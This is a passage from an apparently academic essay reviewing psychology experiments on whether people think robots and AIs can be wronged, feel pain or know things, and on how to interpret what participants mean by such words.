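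They also measured what children would give up. Each of 151 children had four tokens, which they could exchange for a prize or give to the boy, the robot, the bear or a rock. The children gave the rock significantly fewer tokens than the boy or the robot, but the differences among the boy, the robot and the bear were not significant. Some children gave tokens to the rock. The children chose in front of an experimenter, so they may have given tokens to the robot partly to look generous.

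### Which features make harm seem worse?

Robots with human-like bodies usually also talk and smile, so if people would rather harm a robot vacuum cleaner than a humanoid, the reason could be the body, the talking or the smiling. A conjoint experiment separates these features by having people choose between descriptions that combine them at random. AIs with human-like bodies are then no more likely than others to express emotion, so the other features average out over thousands of choices. Any remaining difference between AIs with and without a human-like body is the effect of the body.

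In an experiment for *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 Americans to compare "artificial beings", a label that covered robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. They first told participants that people tend to think it very wrong to harm a child but not very wrong to harm a rock. Each participant then saw 13 pairs of beings and chose which one in each pair would be "more morally wrong to harm". The descriptions used seven of eleven features, most of which a being could have "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent".

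| Feature | Comparison | Rise in the chance that people choose the being (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | great extent v. not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | great extent v. not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | great extent v. not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | great extent v. not at all | 17.6 |
| Body | human-like v. none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | great extent v. not at all | 12.2 |
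| Purpose | companionship v. entertainment | 11.5 |
| Communicates in human language | great extent v. not at all | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | great extent v. not at all | 10.6 |
| Complexity of its program | great extent v. not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | great extent v. somewhat | 8.4 |

Participants had to choose one being from every pair, so the average chance of being chosen was 50%. The reported effects therefore imply that people chose beings that never act on moral judgments about 38% of the time, and beings that do so to a great extent about 62% of the time. These differences are substantial but relative. A participant who thinks that no machine can be wronged still had to pick one from each pair, so the choices don't show whether people think any of these beings can be wronged. Ladak and colleagues separately asked whether it could ever be wrong to harm an artificial being, but the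 figures in the table come from the forced choices.

The ranking is a little odd if participants were concerned for the being itself. Gray and colleagues had found that people are more reluctant to harm characters with a greater capacity for feelings such as pain. Yet trying to avoid damage, the feature closest to pain, matters only about half as much as acting on moral judgments, which is a mark of a moral agent. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening and give them moral consideration only if they show good intentions. A less flattering explanation is that moral, cooperative machines are more useful to us, so harming one is a greater waste.

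The researchers asked 20 new people to explain their choices. They mostly mentioned the AIs themselves, and almost half pointed to features that made the AIs seem more human. They understood "harm" to include both physical and psychological damage. These answers count against the worry that participants were only comparing acts, such as kicking a robot and deleting a program. But they don't show whether participants were concerned for the AI's sake or for people's, because "it cooperates with people" is a fact about the AI and also a reason why people would miss it.

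Ladak and colleagues deliberately described behaviour, such as expressing emotions, and left participants to infer any feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) stated the feelings outright in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four experiments with 2,702 Americans in total, they described Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information. When described as autonomous, Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals. When described as sentient, it had moods and "felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room". All participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

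Participants rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Six were about the treatment of AIs, such as "Physically damaging robots/AIs without their consent is wrong", and three were about fairness, such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to robots/AIs too". Reading about an autonomous Corion instead of a non-autonomous one increased agreement with both the treatment statements (d = 0.44) and the fairness statements (d = 0.33). Reading about a sentient Corion instead of a non-sentient one increased agreement with the fairness statements (d = 0.26), but its effect on the treatment statements was not quite significant (d = 0.24, p = .054).

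The third and fourth experiments described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience accounted for about 4% of the variation in the treatment ratings in the third experiment and 2% in the fourth, while autonomy accounted for about 1% and 2%. The effects on fairness were between 1% and 2%. Participants agreed least with the moral statements when Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient. In the fourth experiment, describing Corion as both did not reliably raise agreement more than describing it as only one.

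The same descriptions had a much larger effect on how people saw Corion's mind. In the second experiment, the average rating of Corion's sentience rose from 6 to 69 on a scale from 0 to 100. If people think that whatever can feel can be wronged, it is surprising that their moral ratings barely changed. The most likely explanation is that all the moral statements were about "robots/AIs" in general. A participant could have been sure that hurting Corion would be wrong and still have seen no reason to worry about a real voice assistant.

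Autonomy raised moral concern even though the description of the autonomous Corion did not mention feelings. But in the first experiment, people who read that description also rated Corion about 30 points higher on sentience, so they may have inferred from its independence that it had feelings, and felt more moral concern for that reason. When Pauketat and colleagues combined all their results, the average effect was larger for sentience (d = 0.90) than for autonomy (d = 0.70). Those averages greatly overstate the effect on moral consideration because they also include ratings of Corion's mind and of the threat from AI.

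### Imagining how a robot could be wronged

In the studies so far, the researchers decided what counted as harming a robot. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, left this to the participants. She showed each of 442 Americans a video of a humanlike, spider-like or machine-like robot called Ray and asked them to write short stories about how a human might treat it. She based her prompts on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral intuitions fall into several distinct groups. There were twelve prompts, covering six of these groups (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty) and their opposites, and each participant answered three.

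Separate prompts asked what it would look like for Ray to be "treated with betrayal" or "treated with oppression", and people had little trouble answering. For harm, they most often described physical attacks (131 mentions), followed by verbal attacks (54) and treating Ray as an object (51). For unfairness, they most often described exclusion (108 mentions). In one story, Ray arrives at a deli in a group of four, and the hostess asks whether they mean three. Some wrongs were specific to machines, such as violating Ray's warranty or tricking it with false data. To keep Ray pure, people suggested showing it wholesome television and keeping it away from books about murder.

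The stories show that people can apply a wide range of moral-patiency terms to a robot and say what each would involve. They can't show how many people believe that a robot can be wronged, because the prompts assumed that Ray could be, and someone who thinks Ray is only a machine can still write a story about it being betrayed. Banks also excluded answers that totally rejected a prompt's premise, so the people most likely to deny that robots are moral patients had less influence on the results.

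Many of the kind acts in the stories also benefited the humans. Some people were loyal to Ray because it was useful or because they were proud to be associated with it, and those who respected its authority often wanted its help. Others treated Ray as an object without meaning to harm it, since they did not think it could experience harm.

Banks and Bowman later developed a rating scale based on the same six foundations. HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) lists the scale's 18 statements, three per foundation, and defines moral patiency as "the extent to which robots warrant moral consideration". The care statements are that the robot should have its opinions considered, be engaged in conversation, and be helped to achieve its goals. None of the 18 statements mentions damage or pain.

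People could accept several of these statements without treating the robot as a moral patient. "This robot should be obeyed" is reasonable advice about a robot that directs traffic, and "This robot should be admired for its skills" fits a chess computer. A parent might agree that a robot "should only be allowed to consume wholesome information" because it will repeat what it learns to the children. By contrast, the only reason to protect a robot from "the harsh realities of humanity" seems to be for the robot's own sake. A high total score could come from either kind of statement, so researchers need to look at the individual answers to find out whether people think a robot can be wronged.

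### Taking the owner out of the question

A researcher can describe a situation in which the indirect reasons no longer apply, instead of asking people for their reasons. Kahn and colleagues did this at the end of their interviews by asking the children to imagine that aliens come to Earth and find no humans, only robots like Robovie. With no people left, nobody's property is at stake, and no human can become callous. Most children still objected to the aliens locking Robovie in a warehouse for a few years (72%), making it their maid (72%), selling it (63%), or crushing it and recycling the material (79%).

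The answers about selling suggest that the scenario didn't work quite as intended. Only 11% of the children had said that a person cannot sell Robovie. If selling Robovie wrongs it, it shouldn't matter whether the seller is a human or an alien. Perhaps the children thought the aliens were taking something that wasn't theirs. They may also have understood "Can a person sell Robovie?" as a question about what is possible or legal, since the interviewers asked whether selling was "all right" only when they asked about the aliens.

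The answers about crushing are more informative because the aliens recycle the material, which makes waste a weaker objection. Even among the 15-year-olds, 57% said that crushing Robovie was not all right. However, the children had hugged Robovie less than an hour earlier, and the interviewers had just asked whether it had feelings and could be their friend, which may have influenced their answers.

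The studies differ a good deal in how far they can separate concern for the robot from these other reasons.

| What participants answered | How someone could give a pro-robot answer without thinking that the robot can be wronged |
|---|---|
| Why was it wrong to put Robovie in the closet? (Kahn and colleagues) | By repeating Robovie's own complaints |
| Is it all right for aliens to crush Robovie? (Kahn and colleagues) | By objecting to aliens who take what isn't theirs |
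| Was it okay to push Drew? (Reinecke and colleagues) | By thinking of the robot's owner, or of Matt's character |
| Is it wrong to damage robots/AIs without their consent? (Pauketat and colleagues) | By ignoring the words about consent and thinking of property |
| Which of two AIs is it more wrong to harm? (Ladak and colleagues) | By choosing the more useful one, or the more human one, because the task requires a choice |
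| Should this robot be respected, obeyed or protected? (HRI Scale Database) | By thinking of its skills, or of its effect on users |
| What would it look like to betray Ray? (Banks) | By writing the story as asked |

Participants can mean "wrong" literally even when their reasons for objecting to harming a robot are indirect. Someone who says it is wrong to smash a hospital's robot because patients depend on it is using "wrong" in the ordinary sense, out of concern for the patients. They aren't describing the robot's design or playing along with a story. But they also aren't saying that the robot itself can be wronged, so their answer shouldn't count as evidence for the literal reading of moral-patiency terms.

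The best support for that reading comes from the children who said that putting Robovie in the closet was unfair to it or hurt its feelings. They gave the same kinds of reasons for Robovie as for a person, as we would expect if they had the same concept in mind. Concern for property or for the experimenter's character therefore can't be the whole explanation. The emotion view is still possible, since a child who feels sorry for Robovie might also say that it has feelings.

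The evidence from adults is much weaker. Most adults who judged the push denied that it hurt the robot. The other experiments asked questions that people could answer by considering the robot's usefulness, or that assumed it could be wronged. A simple improvement would be to tell adults that someone has smashed a robot and ask whom, if anyone, that person has wronged. Researchers could then count those who name the owner separately from those who name the robot.

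## Does harming a robot make people see a mind in it?

People usually object to hurting a thing because they think it can suffer, but learning that it was hurt may also lead them to see a mind in it. In several experiments, people who read that someone had hurt a robot on purpose credited it with slightly more of a mind than people who read that nobody had. *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) reported five experiments on this effect.

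Their participants read about George, a complex social robot with "surprising emotional capabilities" that could detect and show happiness, surprise and fear. In one version, George's caretaker, Dr Richardson, frequently re-oils its circuits. In the other, he frequently stabs a scalpel into its sensors because he envies the robot's creator. Participants who read about the stabbing rated George as having more of a mind. These details of the story come from *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which later reused it.

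Ward and colleagues found the same effect with a patient in a permanent vegetative state and a corpse. People saw more of a mind in each when they read about it being harmed. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes the stories. The patient, Ann, cannot feel pain. Her nurse either looks after her properly or unplugs her food supply every night, hoping that she will starve, because a relative has promised the nurse money. In the other story, a mortician violates the corpse.

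The fifth experiment had the opposite result. Participants read about Sharon, a fully conscious woman, and those who read that her boss physically abused her rated her as less able to feel pain and as having less of a mind overall. Ward and colleagues concluded that harm makes people see more mind in victims who seem to have little or none, and less in victims who clearly have one.

This reversal may have a more mundane explanation. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, suspect that ratings started near the bottom of the scale for the mindless victims and near the top for Sharon. If a disturbing story merely makes people less sure of their answers, their ratings will move towards the middle, so George's will rise and Sharon's will fall.

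The effects were also fairly modest. According to Wieringa and colleagues, the smallest was a d of 0.38. The Association for Psychological Science states in its press release that people attributed "full" minds to the victims, including hunger, self-control and planning for the future, but the victims' ratings could have been higher and still been low.

### How a wrong could produce a victim

The proposed mechanism comes from a theory of moral judgment by Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in which people understand wrongdoing through a mental template with two roles, an agent who acts intentionally and a patient who suffers. When people read about Richardson and his scalpel, they recognise an agent doing something wrong. The template also includes a sufferer, and George is the obvious candidate, so they credit George with the ability to feel pain. They then find it easier to credit George with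 other mental capacities. Ward explained that people sense a wrong, "so someone must be there to receive that wrong". Psychologists call this dyadic completion, because people see one half of a pair and fill in the other.

On this theory, a moral patient is by definition something that seems able to suffer. This category is narrower than that of beings that can be wronged, since reading someone's diary, for example, arguably wrongs them without causing them pain.

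If the mechanism works as described, it favours the literal reading of "pain". People who need a sufferer to make sense of a wrong need one that really suffers, not a machine that merely registers damage. Ward and colleagues assume the literal reading when they call the effect an "intuitive cognitive error", since a participant who said "pain" and meant only that George's sensors detect the scalpel would not be mistaken about George's mind. None of the five experiments asked people what they meant.

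### A burned face

Küster and Swiderska used pictures instead of stories. Each of their 253 participants saw one computer-generated face, either human or robotic, with or without a burn. A hand pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. Participants rated the avatar's capacity for pain from 1 to 7 and answered nine questions about its feelings, personality and consciousness. The researchers averaged the nine answers into a mind score.

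| Picture | Pain, with burn | Pain, no burn | Mind, with burn | Mind, no burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, taser | 2.77 | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| Robot, flower | 2.45 | 1.93 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Human, taser | 5.30 | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Human, flower | 5.97 | 4.32 | 5.37 | 4.05 |

Across all the pictures, the burn reliably raised ratings of both pain and mind, but it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in pain ratings and 3% in mind ratings. Whether the face was human or robotic accounted for 35% and 37%, respectively.

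The effect on perceived mind came mostly from the human faces. The burn raised the robot's mind score by only 0.28 of a point with the taser and 0.16 with the flower, while it raised the score of the human with the flower by 1.32. Küster and Swiderska treated the effect as general because they found no reliable difference in its size between robot and human (p = .139). But with so small a rise for the robot, the result is weak evidence that harm makes people see minds in robots.

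The results don't match the earlier ones very well either. People attributed more mind to the human avatar when it was burned, whereas they had attributed less to Sharon when she was abused. Whether the hand held a taser or a flower also made no reliable difference to the pain or mind ratings, though in a follow-up 27 of 28 people recognised the intentions as hostile and kind. Küster and Swiderska point out that a kind act has an agent and a patient too, so the flower might also prompt people to infer a mind. But a picture of a burn could make people think of pain without their first identifying a wrongdoer, and the pictures didn't show who had caused the burn.

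Küster and Swiderska also used a mediation analysis to study how the burn raised the mind score. The burn might make people think that the avatar feels pain, which might then lead them to credit it with other capacities. If so, the burn should make no difference to the mind score among people who gave the same pain rating. The researchers tested perceived pain and participants' empathy with the avatar together. The burn had raised the mind score by about half a point, and they attributed 0.30 of a point to perceived pain and 0.25 to empathy, which left none of the increase unexplained.

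This doesn't prove that perceived pain came first. Participants answered all the questions after seeing the same picture. Someone who had already decided that the avatar had a mind would probably have rated its pain higher, and the analysis would look the same.

### George again

Wieringa and colleagues used the George story again in two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analyses published in advance and 429 and 677 participants. Some participants read the original description, in which George detects and shows emotions, and others read that George has no emotional abilities. In the story, Richardson then either re-oiled George or stabbed it.

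The first experiment used the original stabbing story. The researchers worried that readers might see the robot's creator as Richardson's real target, so in the second experiment they made Richardson the creator. In this version, he stabbed George because he was bored with the upkeep, and he knew that he was harming the robot. Participants rated whether the robot was capable of experiencing pain, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

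| Average agreement that George can feel pain | Stabbed | Re-oiled |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, George shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| Experiment 1, no emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Experiment 2, George shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Experiment 2, no emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 |

The stabbing reliably raised the ratings in both experiments (d of about 0.2 in the first and 0.3 in the second). George's emotional abilities affected the ratings much more, accounting for 8% and 14% of the variation in them, compared with 1% and 2% for the stabbing. Wieringa and colleagues had expected the stabbing to have a larger effect when George showed emotions, but found no good evidence of this.

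Every average is well below the midpoint of 4, and the main change was that fewer people strongly disagreed. But in the second experiment, the ratings of the stabbed, emotional George had a standard deviation of 1.82. With that average and spread, at least 6% of people must have agreed, answering 5 or more, and the true share may be higher. The dispute is about what these few people meant.

If readers look for a victim, making Richardson the creator should have strengthened the effect, because the story no longer had an envied colleague who could be the victim. The increase was larger in the second experiment for the emotional George (0.59 of a point, against 0.34 in the first), but about the same for the unemotional George (0.23 against 0.25). The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison gives the theory little support.

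### More pain but no more mind

Wieringa and colleagues also asked about 18 other capacities, such as fear and making plans. Ward and colleagues had found that harm raised ratings of mind in general, but here it did not. The unemotional George in the first experiment averaged 2.51 whether Richardson stabbed it or oiled it, and the emotional George averaged 3.76 when stabbed and 3.82 when oiled. These experiments replicated the effect of harm only for the perceived capacity to feel pain, which they measured with one question.

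The claim in their paper's title, that people both anthropomorphise and dehumanise a harmed robot, comes from a mediation analysis. In the second experiment, the stabbing raised pain ratings, and people who gave higher pain ratings also gave higher mind ratings, which added 0.20 of a point to George's mind score. But among people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing rated George's mind 0.21 lower, so the two effects cancelled out. The corresponding effects in the first experiment were 0.13 and −0.18.

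Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may deny George a mind in order to justify the harm, as meat-eaters sometimes do with animals. They also consider that people may automatically sense a victim and then reason that there isn't one, or may deny robots a mind because they find a robot with feelings eerie.

The negative effect may not need any of these explanations. The stabbing raised pain ratings but left mind ratings where they were. The two paths have to add up to the total effect, so if the path through pain is positive and the total is about zero, the other path must be negative. Suppose the word "scalpel" raises everyone's pain rating a little and changes nothing else. Someone who answers 3 for pain after reading the stabbing story would have answered a bit less than 3 after the oiling story, and so probably thinks less of George's mind than someone who answers 3 after the oiling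 story. Comparing readers with the same pain rating would then show "dehumanisation" even though the stabbing hadn't changed how anyone saw George's mind.

### Wrong, but not painful

As a group, participants thought Richardson was wrong to stab George but denied that George could feel it. On a scale from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"), they rated the stabbing 2.33 on average in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, while they rated re-oiling just over 5.

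This is some evidence against the idea that people need a sufferer to make sense of a wrong. The stronger evidence is that George's emotional abilities made no reliable difference to how wrong the stabbing seemed, although they considerably affected how far people thought George could feel pain. If people thought the stabbing was wrong because it hurt George, stabbing the emotional robot should have seemed worse.

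People may have been thinking of the waste, or of what the stabbing showed about Richardson's character. They rated him as much less kind and helpful in general when he stabbed George. The stabbing accounted for 36% and 22% of the variation in these ratings, a far larger effect than it had on perceived pain. Richardson was described as George's creator, which should have weakened objections about damaging someone else's property, yet people still condemned him. Concern about cruelty would therefore explain these judgments just as well as concern for George.

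### Repairing a robot

If people infer that someone suffers when they read about harm, they should also infer that someone benefits when they read about help. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this in Japan with 129 people, about half of them aged 20 or under. Participants imagined that a relative's humanlike housework robot, HK-12, had broken down. For half the participants, "you" then either repaired the robot or moved it to the next room. For the others, the relative did.

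Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves rated it as more capable of feeling pleasure than those who imagined moving it (p = .004). When the relative did the repair, the ratings showed no significant difference (p = .872). Tanibe and colleagues take the first result as evidence of dyadic completion. However, the relative's repair also involves an agent and a recipient, so by the same logic it should lead readers to attribute a mind to the robot. Participants in the George experiments were also only onlookers.

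Perhaps people who have fixed something like to think that it appreciates the effort. Their other answers fit this explanation, because imagining the repair made people more reluctant to throw HK-12 away but not more reluctant to hit it with a bat. People can be reluctant to throw away a toaster they have just mended without thinking it has feelings. If they had come to think HK-12 had feelings, we would expect their reluctance to hit it to increase at least as much as their reluctance to throw it away.

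### What the readings make of the effect

The technical view, on which "George can feel pain" is a remark about George's design, could explain why ratings differ between the two stories. Richardson's scalpel doesn't change how engineers designed George, but the stories reveal different things about that design. Readers of the stabbing story learn that George has sensors that a scalpel can damage, while readers of the other story learn about circuits that need oil. Wieringa and colleagues worry that mentioning the damaged sensors may have interfered with their results. A better test would have Richardson harm George without touching a sensor, and would tell both groups about the sensors.

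The emotion view explains the effect easily, since people probably feel sorrier for a robot when someone stabs it. This view would predict Küster and Swiderska's finding that empathy explained nearly as much as perceived pain, but so would the view that people feel sorry for things they believe to be in pain. On fictionalism, people might say the robot can feel because that makes sense of the story, since an envious man has more reason to torment a robot that can feel.

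The habit view fits best if the effect is a reflex that disappears on reflection. Wieringa and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw fewer victims in seemingly harmless wrongs when they had time to think than when they had to answer quickly. Their own participants didn't have to hurry. Judging by the cut-offs for excluding hasty answers, the typical participant took about four and a half minutes in the first experiment and eight in the second. The effect on pain ratings still appeared, which is some evidence for belief. But without hurried participants for comparison, we can't tell whether reflection had already removed most of the effect. People can also take a long time over a questionnaire without thinking hard about any one answer.

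If participants meant their answers literally, the stabbing persuaded a few people that George can feel pain, or made others less sure that it can't. The results are consistent with this, but not with the stronger claim that reading about cruelty makes people in general believe in robot minds, since most participants still denied that George feels anything.

### The corpse

The literal reading explains Ann's case well. Readers learned that she could not feel pain, but doctors can be wrong about such patients, and a story about somebody starving her gives readers a reason to worry that hers were. But it is much harder to believe that a mortician's crime made people think the corpse might feel something.

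If ratings of a corpse rise without anyone believing that it has a mind, then a similar rise for a robot is poor evidence that people believe the robot has one. Defenders of the literal reading could reply that some participants believe in an afterlife or were thinking of the person who died. Philosophers who hold that we can harm the dead often argue similarly that the victim is the person who was once alive, not the body. A participant who thinks this way could use "pain" and "fear" in their ordinary senses to describe the living person. George was never alive, so this reply would mean that the corpse and the robot are not comparable, and it would leave George's ratings unexplained.

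Not all the rival readings explain the corpse result better. The technical view can't explain it, because nobody designed the corpse to do anything. Fictionalism works only if participants pretend that the corpse is conscious, and the story gives them no reason to. The emotion view explains it best, since people can be horrified on behalf of a dead body that they know feels nothing. Habit could also contribute, because people often talk about the dead in the present tense and say that a grandmother "wouldn't like" what someone has done to her house.

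## When people say a robot knows something, do they mean it?

Many people agree that machines know things, though few agree that machines feel pain. They may think a machine knows things as a person does. On the technical view, they mean only that it is built to act as if it knew.

### Three ways to predict a car

People often use mental words for devices they don't think have minds. A driver might say that the satnav thinks the car is still on the motorway. If a passenger asked whether it really has thoughts, the driver would probably say no and explain that it hasn't updated its position.

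Dennett's distinction between three stances, or ways of predicting what a thing will do, helps to explain why people talk like this. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, illustrate the stances with cars. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a car will do from the laws of nature, such as the chemistry of burning petrol. Someone who takes the design stance considers what the parts are for, and predicts that pressing the accelerator will speed the car up because it opens a valve that lets more air into the engine. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the car as having beliefs and desires, and says that a self-driving car is indicating because it "wants" to change lanes. This explanation leaves out nearly everything about how the car works, but any passenger can use it.

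A defender of the technical view can add that people know engineers design robots, so they can take the intentional stance for convenience while believing that only the design explanation is strictly true. On this view, when people say that a robot knows the way to the kitchen, they mean that its makers built it to get there as reliably as someone who knows the way. They mean something else when they say it about a guest, because a guest has no makers.

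The intentional stance can't establish this view by itself because, as Figdor points out, people also take it towards each other. And Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness* that, on Dennett's account, people make the same predictions whether or not they believe that the states they attribute really exist.

The technical view also holds only if knowing involves more in people than in machines. A woman knows her phone number while she is asleep, so knowing something doesn't require thinking about it. If "she knows the number" means only that she has it stored and can use it when needed, then her phone knows it too, and "it is built to act as if it knew" describes a way of knowing rather than an imitation of it. The two readings differ only if people also use "knows" to mean something the phone lacks, such as understanding what the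 number is for.

### Flies that decide

Figdor's argument for the literal reading is about biologists' language, not robots. Biologists write that neurons prefer, that fruit flies decide and that bacteria communicate. Her position, which she calls Literalism, is that such words refer to the same capacities in humans and nonhumans. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she reaches this position by arguing against three other interpretations of the scientists' words, as nonsense, as metaphor and as technical language.

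Part of Figdor's evidence is that mathematical models of human decisions also fit other species. *Why I am not a Literalist* (Drayson, 2020) describes one of her main examples, the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a person has to decide which of two blurry images contains a face. In the model, evidence for the two options builds up in random jerks until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. Blurrier images make the evidence build up more slowly, so people take longer and make more mistakes. DasGupta and colleagues trained fruit flies to choose the stronger of two odours, and the same model correctly predicted how the flies performed when the odours were harder to tell apart. Figdor takes this as evidence that flies and humans share a capacity for making decisions.

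She compares this with eyesight. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor points out that people first understood vision from their own case but now accept that animals with very different eyes, such as the mantis shrimp, also really see. She thinks the same is happening to words for thinking. She also says that nothing in the meaning of these words limits them to living things, and that advances in artificial intelligence may well extend them further.

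Drayson replies that a model can fit two things that have little else in common. Engineers use equations from fluid dynamics to predict the flow of traffic, and nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. In other models of decision-making, people work out what the problem is, recall their options and choose a rule for comparing them. Those models don't fit flies at all. Figdor accepts that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, scientists would have good reasons to deny that the water was deciding anything. Drayson thinks we have similar reasons to deny that flies make decisions.

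These objections are about whether flies really decide, so they don't show that scientists use "decide" in a special sense. Drayson also argues that even if Figdor is right about flies, our concept of deciding need not have changed, because scientists may have discovered that more things decide than we thought. This argument counts against Figdor's claim that the concept is changing radically, but it fits the literal reading of robot talk, which holds that people apply an old concept to new things.

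Figdor's argument is hard to apply to robots because it concerns scientists who have evidence that a human model fits something else, whereas participants in robot experiments have only read a few sentences about a machine. Her challenge to the technical view still applies. Its defenders must explain why a word changes its meaning when people apply it to something new, without assuming that only humans have the real capacity. *Reply to Figdor* (García Rodríguez, 2020) argues that Figdor is the one who begs the question.

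### An older sense of "know"

Edouard Machery's objection to Figdor is a stronger challenge to the literal reading of robot talk. Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, argues that most of these scientific uses merely extend senses the words already had, and that those senses may be behaviourist, referring only to how a thing behaves. "Know" may have such a sense in everyday English. People say that a lift knows which floor it is on without seeming to report a discovery about lifts.

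If so, the technical view can take a better form than the one Noh argues against, in which speakers explicitly intend to express a technical concept. Someone who says that a river runs through the town doesn't have to intend a special sense of "run", because the word already has one. A participant could likewise agree, in ordinary English, that a robot knows something without expressing the concept they would express about a colleague. Evidence that participants don't have explicit technical intentions wouldn't count against this version.

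Another commentator, Eric Schwitzgebel, mainly supports Figdor. His *Against the Mind-Package View of Minds* (2019) criticises the assumption that a thing has either the whole package of feelings, preferences, plans and understanding or none of it. He thinks a thing can have some of these capacities without the others, although he admits the package view strongly influences our intuitions. In the journal version, *Against the mind package view of minds* (2020), he notes that people who hold the package view without realising it will find it absurd to attribute preferences to something that has no feelings.

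When people say that a robot knows things but feels nothing, their ratings don't show whether they mean it literally. If they believe that knowing requires the ability to feel, they can't consistently think that the robot literally knows anything, so they are probably speaking loosely, but they could mean it literally if they believe that a mind can have one ability without the other.

In *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, Figdor (2020) replied to Drayson, Machery and Schwitzgebel and concluded that the exchange had strengthened Literalism. But to tell whether ordinary people speak literally when they say a robot knows something, we need evidence about what they mean.

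### Noh's argument by elimination

Noh adapts Figdor's argument to experiments with ordinary people. He argues that the technical, habit and emotion views all fail to explain how people use agency-terms for AI robots. Since no plausible non-literal reading is left, he concludes that people use these terms to express much the same concepts about robots as about humans.

Noh's argument works only if his list of non-literal readings is complete, and it omits fictionalism. He also seems to assume that a single non-literal reading has to explain everyone's answers. If half of the participants described the robot's design and the other half spoke out of habit, neither reading would fit the overall results, even though nobody spoke literally.

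Noh argues against the technical view using the iCub questionnaire, in which Marchesi and colleagues' participants sometimes preferred a mental description of the robot to a mechanical one. This counts against the idea that people only ever want to talk about a robot's design, since the mechanical description was also available to these participants.

However, the two descriptions usually made different claims about the robot. "iCub classifies cubes by color" describes a sorting task, while "iCub would like to keep this cube" suggests that iCub won't hand the cube over. A participant who thought that engineers had programmed iCub to hold on to cubes should have preferred the second sentence, even if they understood "would like" in a purely technical sense. A fairer test would offer a technical paraphrase of the mental sentence, such as "iCub is programmed to act as if it wanted to keep this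 cube". If people still preferred the original, that would be stronger evidence against the technical view.

Noh's other evidence comes from brain activity. Bossi, Willemse and colleagues (2020), in *The human brain reveals resting state activity patterns*, recorded electrical activity through the scalp using an electroencephalogram (EEG). They found that brain activity at rest could predict whether a person tended to explain a robot's behaviour in mental or mechanical terms. The pattern resembled activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that earlier research had linked to social thinking. Activity during the judgments also suggested a connection with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want.

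Noh cites this study and several others as evidence that people use similar mechanisms to think about humans and robots. The argument is that if people use the same part of the brain to work out what a robot wants and what a friend wants, they probably have the same concept of wanting in mind.

The brain data don't support this very strongly. *What is your attitude towards a humanoid robot?*, a statement from the researchers' institute, IIT, reports that the activity correlates with whether people attribute intentions to robots or see them as "mindless things". This correlation gives some evidence about who uses mental language for robots but little about what they mean by it.

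Brain-scanning studies that compare human and robot partners have produced mixed results. Stuart and Kneer mention a study of 20 people in which regions associated with theory of mind became more active as their partner became more human-like, from a computer through two kinds of robot to a person. But *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* (Wykowska, 2020) describes another in which human partners activated these regions and robots and computer programs did not. Even if robots always activated them, that would not necessarily mean people believe robots have minds, since people presumably also use their social abilities to follow what a detective in a novel knows, without believing that the detective exists.

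### Jarvis and the fertiliser

Stuart and Kneer tested the technical view more directly, by letting people take back the word "knew". They recruited 614 Americans online and excluded those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds, which left 513. Each participant read a story in which Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions".

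In the story, Jarvis tries to increase the yield with a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants then read "Jarvis knows this" and others "Jarvis does not know this". In one ending, the season was dry, the fertiliser severely polluted the water and many people fell seriously ill. In the other, the season was rainy, the rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Three agents, two states of knowledge and two outcomes made twelve versions, and each participant read one.

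Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated two statements, "Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater" and "Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater", from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"). The table shows how much of the variation in each rating was due to each of the three differences between the stories. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

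| Rating | Human, company or robot | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis knew | 0.9% | 57.4%* | 0.2% |
| Jarvis wanted to pollute | 0.6% | 13.2%* | 0.0% |
| The action was wrong | 0.1% | 18.9%* | 1.8%* |
| Jarvis deserves blame | 3.8%* | 21.9%* | 0.2% |

For the human, the company and the robot, the average rating for "knew" was above the midpoint when the story said that Jarvis knew and below it when the story said that Jarvis did not know. Participants didn't accept in any version that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water.

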